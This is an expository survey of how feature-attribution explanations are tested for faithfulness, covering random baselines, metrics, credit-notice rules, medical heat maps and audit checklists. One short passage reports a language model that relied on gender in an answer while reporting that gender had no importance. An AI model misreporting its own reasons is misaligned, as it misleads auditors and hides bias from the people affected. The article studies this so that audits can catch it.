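User studies often lack a suitable baseline too. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) complain that most studies compare a new explanation with no explanation. They argue that almost any explanation, even an incorrect one, will make users more satisfied. A meaningless explanation would be a better control, for the same reason that a random ranking is a better control than an untouched input.

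### A high score that random choices can match

Basu and Chakraborty show how much a missing baseline can matter. They tested ten language models on six reasoning tasks with two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for a total of 120 configurations. The explanations consisted of steps from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They counted a raw score above 0.5 as favourable, and a win rate against random selections above 55% as favourable.

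The two verdicts disagreed in 53 of the 120 configurations (44%). The raw score gave the favourable verdict in 49 of those 53 (92%). Basu and Chakraborty describe the 44% as a result for comprehensiveness, but it is the share of all 120 configurations, and their examples include sufficiency.

In one case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered commonsense questions. Its explanations had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, but a win rate of only 19%. Suppose for simplicity that both figures came from one question and 100 random selections of steps. Then 81 of the random selections scored at least 0.95. Even if the other 19 scored zero, the random average would be at least 0.81 × 0.95 = 0.77. Someone who saw only the 0.95 would think the explanation had found the steps that mattered, but removing most random selections of the same size did at least as much damage.

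The 19% win rate can also mislead, because the test counts ties as losses. If all 81 comparisons that the explanation didn't win were ties, and each counted as half a win, the win rate would be 59.5%, which passes the 55% threshold. No score can exceed 1, so no random selection can have beaten the explanation's 0.95 by more than 0.05. The 0.95 is therefore poor evidence that the explanation was faithful, but the win rate doesn't prove that it was worse than random.

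The thresholds affect the headline figures. DeYoung and colleagues set no pass mark for ERASER, and the highest comprehensiveness in their results is 0.437, for LIME on e-SNLI. Random scores got 0.081 there, so LIME did well, but it would fail a cut-off of 0.5. The same cut-off is lenient on the chain-of-thought tasks. Raising it to 0.9 would remove three of the six disagreements that Basu and Chakraborty give as examples. The 92% figure also depends on the cut-off, because when more raw scores pass, more of the disagreements will have a favourable raw score.

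Two of those six examples are sufficiency scores of 0.75 and 0.79, which are counted as favourable in the comparison. Lower sufficiency is better on ERASER's scale, so these would be bad scores unless Basu and Chakraborty reversed the scale. They also write that benchmarks like ERASER give raw scores without showing whether an explanation beats random tokens. ERASER's results already include a random row for every dataset, so Basu and Chakraborty's addition is the win rate.

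On a set of mathematics problems, explanations for Gemini 3 had a comprehensiveness of 0.73 and a win rate of 56%. Explanations for Llama had a higher comprehensiveness but a much lower win rate, so no cut-off on comprehensiveness could accept the Gemini explanations and reject the Llama ones.

Random scores can also expose a faulty test. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) examines explanations that score human-understandable concepts, such as stripes, instead of pixels. The researchers took a perfect explanation and replaced its importance scores with random ones. Earlier measures of faithfulness gave both versions the same result because they never used the importance scores. A paper that relied on one of those measures could report excellent faithfulness for a random ranking of concepts.

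### How the ROAR result faded

Readers may not learn of a failure even when a paper includes a random baseline. In the first version of the ROAR abstract, Hooker and colleagues wrote that several methods were less accurate than random. They changed this to "less accurate or on par" in the second version and "not better than" in the published one. The published paper's results section still reports that the basic methods "consistently perform worse" than random, and its conclusion uses "worse or on par".

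The strongest wording fits nearly all of the comparisons. Someone who reads only the published abstract would probably conclude that the methods perform the same as a random baseline, and would have no reason to look for a cause such as the negative scores that Cai and colleagues later identified.

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that complete and linear attribution methods cannot guarantee better results than random guessing. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical practice, describes it in much the same way. Neither mentions the comparison with random guessing, which is the part a user most needs to know.

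A small tally of four papers shows how differently researchers present such results. It is an illustration, not a sample.

| Paper | Random baseline | Results below random | Mentioned in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | Yes | 42 of 45, for three basic methods | As "not better than" random |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Yes | 7 of 42 | No |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | Yes | 15 of 180 | No, but in the results section |
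| Basu and Chakraborty | Yes | 18 of 56, for English texts with deletion | Yes |

These counts include every score below the random baseline, however small the difference, so some of these scores probably fell below it by chance. Six of the seven such scores in ERASER are for sufficiency, and none of the seven are for LIME.

Of the four papers, only Basu and Chakraborty's plainly reports results below random in its abstract, and they had reason to, because such results show why their test is needed. None of the four set out to promote a new attribution method. Researchers promoting one have more to lose from including a random baseline, so this tally can't show how often they report it.

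### Choice of metrics, averages and error bars

With dozens of metrics available, a researcher can find one on which almost any method scores well. Suppose a method is no better than random and its inventor tries ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real tests overlap, which lowers this figure, but the inventor can also run more tests by varying the dataset, the share of features removed and the values that replace them.

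Nauta and colleagues sort tests by which of twelve properties of a good explanation they measure. Of the papers that introduced a method and tested it quantitatively, 73 (about 40%) tested only one property, often agreement with prior expectations. Readers of those papers can't tell whether the method would do poorly on the other properties.

In ERASER's e-SNLI results, attention beat random on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but did worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). DeYoung and colleagues published both measures. If they had published only comprehensiveness, attention would have looked slightly better than random.

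Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that authors state the assumptions behind their attributions, such as the baseline input. The checklist would help readers spot choices that favor the result, but it wouldn't reveal tests that the authors ran and didn't report.

Averaging over datasets can hide a failure even when a paper reports every test. With replacement as the removal operator, attention in Llama 3.2 had these win rates in Basu and Chakraborty's experiments:

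| Dataset | Win rate |
|---|---|
| IMDB | 91.8% |
| AG News | 56.9% |
| SST-2 | 52.7% |
| e-SNLI | 42.6% |
| Average | 61.0% |

The average is just above 60%, the level at which Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful, even though attention lost to most random selections on e-SNLI. Averaging the e-SNLI result with the 86.4% from deletion would give 64.5%, which would also hide that loss. They mostly report the two operators separately for this reason.

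A win rate for one dataset is also an average over texts. A figure of 50% could mean that the ranking performs at chance on every text, or that it beats every random selection on half the texts and loses to all of them on the other half, which would be a serious problem for anyone whose text was in the losing half. Publishing the spread of win rates across texts would distinguish these cases.

Without error bars, readers can't tell a small deficit from luck. If a ranking carries no information, its win rate on each text is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, which gives a standard deviation of about 29 points. The 95% margin for an average over n texts is then

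1.96 × 29 / √n

or about 2.5 points for 500 texts and 8 points for 50. A win rate of 45% is good evidence of a result below random in the first case but not in the second. ERASER's results table doesn't include the spread of the random scores, so readers can't tell whether a tiny deficit, such as attention's comprehensiveness on the clinical trial articles, means anything.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper describes a similar test on an untrained BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's internal activations correlated with sentiment across 300 film-review sentences at the usual 5% significance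 level.

A correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove those correlations. In harder cases, an effect is well above chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a network with random weights. The paper therefore recommends reporting uncertainty and also testing against randomly weighted networks. For attribution methods, this is a stricter test than comparison with a random ranking, because a map that only marks edges can sometimes beat a random ranking.

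## Using attributions as evidence in audits

Auditors, lenders and doctors use attributions to decide whether to rely on a model, or to tell someone why it reached a decision. In experiments, attributions have sometimes helped people confirm a fault they already suspected, but have been much less reliable at revealing an unknown one. An attribution that scores worse than random can make a biased model look fair.

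### Legal duties to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give refused applicants notice of the principal reasons. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Shanklin and colleagues). The creditor may not omit a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances next time. A notice based on an inaccurate attribution would work against both aims.

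In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator, withdrew guidance confirming that the duty to give reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. That duty remains, and so does the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. But a 2026 rule removed the effects test, under which a policy could count as discriminatory because of its results even if it treated everyone alike.

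According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the EU's AI Act calls for people to understand the reliability and risk of bias of AI tools that support their decisions. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A supplier might offer heat maps to help meet such duties, but a map that nobody has tested for faithfulness provides little evidence about a tool's reliability or bias.

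### What the credit-notice case settles

A lender has to choose a test before it can check whether its notices are faithful. Shanklin and colleagues describe a test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They fit eight published tests into this scheme, which covers only tests that leave the model unchanged and so excludes ROAR.

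The scheme shows why good tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. A bare list of features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. The comprehensiveness metric tests the first reading, and the sufficiency metric tests the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation is for, so more precise measurement won't settle the disagreement.

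Their case study is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a notice. It combines related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. A Shapley value divides the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues work out a faithfulness test that ranks notices in the same order:

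faithfulness of N = correlation, over groups D, between s(x) − s(x without D) and |N ∩ D| / k

The test replaces the values of each group of factors with those from the reference profile and measures how far the predicted risk of default falls on a log-odds scale. A notice that lists k factors does well if the risk falls furthest when the group includes many of them. Because the test weights the groups to match the Shapley formula, the procedure's own choice of factors always scores best, so a lender who ran the test would learn nothing about whether that choice was right.

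A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the reference profile should sit close to the line between approval and refusal. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but the example given for it uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. The official interpretation gives two example methods. One compares the applicant's scores with the averages among applicants who met or slightly exceeded the passing score, and the other uses the averages among all applicants, so the rules permit a profile near the line but don't require one.

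There is no settled way to treat factors that matter only in combination. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

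The same numbers give a removal score and a retention score for every possible notice:

| Factors in the notice | Fall in score when both are corrected | Score that remains when only these two are adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries (chosen) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history and credit use | 4 | 4 |
| Missed payments and one of the interacting factors | 7 | 3 |
| Inquiries and one of the interacting factors | 6.5 | 2.5 |
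| Random pair, on average | 6.1 | 3.4 |

Higher scores are better in both columns. The chosen notice scores worse than a random one on removal but better than any other on retention. Choosing the two factors with the largest individual effects would not fix this, since that pair has the worst removal score. Individual effects can also miss a cause. If a penalty applied whenever either of two factors was adverse, and both were, correcting only one would change nothing, so each would have an individual effect of zero.

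The removal score is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix. The rules don't specify how to divide a joint effect, so a lender that uses the Shapley value has to justify that choice.

### Finding a fault that nobody has described

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut the user doesn't know about. The researchers, some of whom had worked on the 2018 sanity checks, trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They made some of the networks faulty by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

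They confirmed each shortcut by adding the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes. A network counted as faulty if its prediction switched to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

These are the average similarities between saliency maps for the hand X-rays with the tag, where 1 means identical:

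| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tag visible, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tag visible, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against normal network, no tag visible | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The tag stood out in the maps of both the faulty and the normal network, so seeing it there was weak evidence of a fault. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with watermarks. The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the signal was known in advance.

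An auditor who doesn't know about the tag might look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault in this case. The figures support this most clearly for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps looked much the same for both networks. The other methods gave quite different maps for the two networks, but an auditor usually has no normal version of the network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts.

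Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty network was 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 3 for the faulty network, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts, and 4 for a normal network. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty network. Its median rating was 2 only among participants who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw a concept-based explanation, which scores ideas that the user specifies in advance.

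The direct check that established which networks were faulty would make a better audit tool than the maps, but it requires someone to think of the signal first. *RoentMod* applies a similar check to chest X-rays by adding synthetic signs of one disease to a healthy scan and measuring how the predictions for other conditions change. Its developers first discarded the altered scans that human readers had judged unrealistic.

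### Heat maps on medical scans

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven attribution methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM generally did best, but compared with a separate group of radiologists, its overlap with the outlines was 26.6% lower on average and its top-ranked point fell inside an outline 29.4% less often.

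The model scored 0.969 at detecting medical devices such as pacemakers (0.5 is guessing), but Grad-CAM's top point landed on a device only 36% of the time. The model might have recognised these patients by something else in the X-ray, in which case the maps could be faithful. Overlap with an expert's outline measures plausibility, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the mismatch comes from the model or the attribution method.

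*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2024) used a variant of the insertion test that plots the network's confidence against the amount of information restored to a blurred scan. On brain scans, a random mask scored 0.705 and beat every method. The best method, ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients, scored 0.579. On chest X-rays, the random mask scored 0.683 and beat five of seven methods, and ScoreCAM came last at 0.491.

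Brima and Atemkeng consider this measure unstable and recommend combining it with visual inspection. But inspection can't establish whether a map is faithful, and ScoreCAM's maps looked among the clearest on both kinds of scan. A second version of the test, based on accuracy instead of confidence, gave most methods an area of about zero, so it barely distinguished them. Repeating the tests with another starting image, and with random masks as compact as the maps, would show whether the methods or the measure caused the low scores.

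Explanations may increase clinicians' trust in a model without helping them spot its mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of which used attributions. Trust increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the model got wrong. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI's advice in 86% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made it wrong.

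Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that radiologists looking for lung lesions reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8% with heat-map explanations and 79.1% with predictions alone. Both groups had a detection rate of 90.4%, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. This is good evidence that the explanations were useful for that task, but not that they were faithful, because the comparison group saw no heat maps rather than random ones.

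An explanation that exposes a model's fault may still not help the model's users. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which biased models seriously reduced clinicians' accuracy even when explanations showed that the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

### Explaining a closed model through an open one

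Makers of commercial language models often provide only the models' outputs, so an auditor can't compute gradients or read attention weights. One alternative is to study an open model and assume that the explanation also applies to the commercial one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

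They removed one sentence or one word at a time from BoolQ questions and passages, and recorded the change in the log-odds of the two possible answers. They measured agreement between models by r², the squared correlation, which is 1 when one model's values predict the other's perfectly. These are the medians over pairs of models:

| What they compared | Removing sentences | Removing words |
|---|---|---|
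| Log-odds of the answers | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Removal effects | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Average attention weights, open models only | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Attention in an open model against removal effects in any model | 0.002 | 0.002 |

For pairs of one open and one closed model, the median agreement when sentences were removed was 0.404. Models with similar answers therefore often relied on different parts of the text, especially when the test removed single words. Repeated runs gave an r² of at least 0.913, so random variation explains little of the disagreement over sentences.

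Attention weights agreed closely between models but predicted almost nothing about the removal effects. This is partly because an attention weight can't be negative, whereas removing a sentence can move the answer in either direction. Comparing the weights with the size of the effects would be a fairer test of whether attention identifies important text, and attention weights have often beaten random choice in other removal tests. But an auditor also needs to know the direction of each effect, to tell evidence for a decision from evidence against it.

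Auditors can still use an open model to decide where to look. Chlenski and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict which sentence in a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap method and 29% for chance. On the other questions, it was right 47% of the time.

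The auditor can then remove that sentence from the closed model's input, without access to the model's internals. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces don't provide probabilities. For such models, an auditor could instead count how often removing the sentence changes the answer.

### How a ranking can clear a biased model

Suppose a lender refuses many more women than men and says that their finances explain the difference. Its model calculates

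risk = 1.5 × min(1, 10·x₁) + 0.2 × (x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀)

where x₁ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the other nine features measure financial problems from 0 (none) to 2 (severe). The lender refuses anyone with a risk above 2.5. A woman with a 1 on every financial feature has a risk of 3.3 and gets a refusal. A man with the same finances has a risk of 1.8 and gets the loan.

An auditor ranks the features by gradient × input and reads the top three for each refused applicant. Sex always scores exactly zero, because the first term has levelled off for women, making its gradient zero, and the input is zero for men. In the woman's case, each financial feature scores 0.2, so sex comes last and the lender appears to have told the truth.

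This ranking is worse than random, because removing its top three features lowers her risk by 0.6, while removing three random features lowers it by 0.99 on average. A random list of three would include sex for about 30% of refused women. That wouldn't be evidence of bias, since every other feature would appear just as often, but it might prompt the auditor to test sex directly. Changing only x₁ from 1 to 0 would reverse the decision.

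*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar failure when a language model describes its own reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answer to a question about who was good at maths depended partly on gender, but the model reported that gender had no importance. An audit that chooses factors to test in proportion to their reported importance would probably miss gender's influence. The paper therefore recommends keeping a minimum probability of testing the identity factor, whatever the model reports.

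### Reversing a bad ranking

Reversing a ranking that is reliably worse than random can still mislead an auditor. In the lending example, the reversed ranking puts sex first and exposes the bias. But if another lender's model has the same financial terms and ignores sex, gradient × input also gives sex a score of zero, so the reversed ranking again puts sex first and wrongly suggests that the model is biased. Only a test that changes the applicant's sex can distinguish between the two models.

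Reversing a ranking also needs to work for different inputs and removal operators. In Basu and Chakraborty's experiments, attention in Llama 3.2 scored better than most random selections with deletion but worse than most with replacement on the same task. An auditor would therefore keep the ranking after the deletion test but might reverse it after the replacement test. The gradient's results for GPT-2 changed just as sharply with the prompt, so a reversal that helped with one wording could do harm with another.

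Checking whether a reversal is justified can take far more work than answering the original question. With 50 random sets and two operators, the auditor needs 102 model evaluations per applicant, because the explanation and every random set must be tested with both operators. Testing the effect of the applicant's sex takes only two. Reversal could save effort only if an auditor showed that it was justified on a sample and then applied it to many similar cases with many features in question.

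### A minimum check

An auditor who wants to rely on a ranking could start with the following checks:

1. Compare the explanation with random sets of the same size, and count losses and ties as well as wins, because a one-sided p-value can't identify a ranking that is reliably worse.
2. Draw enough random sets. With 50, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. An auditor who examines 20 applicants separately and divides a 5% significance level among them needs at least 399 sets for each.
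3. Use at least two removal operators. For a loan application, one could insert the values of an applicant who only just passed, and the other could sample values from other applications.
4. Test the model in use, on the kind of data it handles. Basu and Chakraborty contrast this with F-Fidelity, a method that adjusts the model to altered inputs before testing it. That removes some of the distortion from unfamiliar inputs, but the results no longer describe the model as deployed.
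5. Change the feature at issue directly, whatever its attribution score. Change it together with related features too, in case they interact or one can replace another.

In the lending example, the comparison with random sets would show that something was wrong with the ranking, but only the direct test would identify sex as the missing feature. A ranking can also beat random and still hide the feature that matters most. If the nine financial features had effects of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9, removing the top three would lower the risk by 2.4, compared with an average of 1.8 for three features chosen at random. Sex would still rank last, even though its effect of 1.5 is the largest.

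Direct tests also have limits. A model with no field for sex may still infer it from other information, such as an applicant's shopping history. The auditor then has to change those features together in a realistic way, which is much harder than changing one field.

### Attributions as leads

An audit of a credit model with ten factors hardly needs attributions, because the lender can test changes to each factor and to all 45 pairs of factors before it sends a notice. A 224 × 224 image has more than a billion pairs of pixels, and nobody can test every combination of pixels that might form a hospital tag.

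Attributions are more useful in the second case, because they can suggest which combinations to test. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier study that used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. An auditor with that lead can put a wolf on grass or a dog on snow and see whether the answer changes. Missing a real fault can be much worse than running a few extra tests on a false lead, so a low score is not a good reason to leave a protected characteristic or a known shortcut untested.
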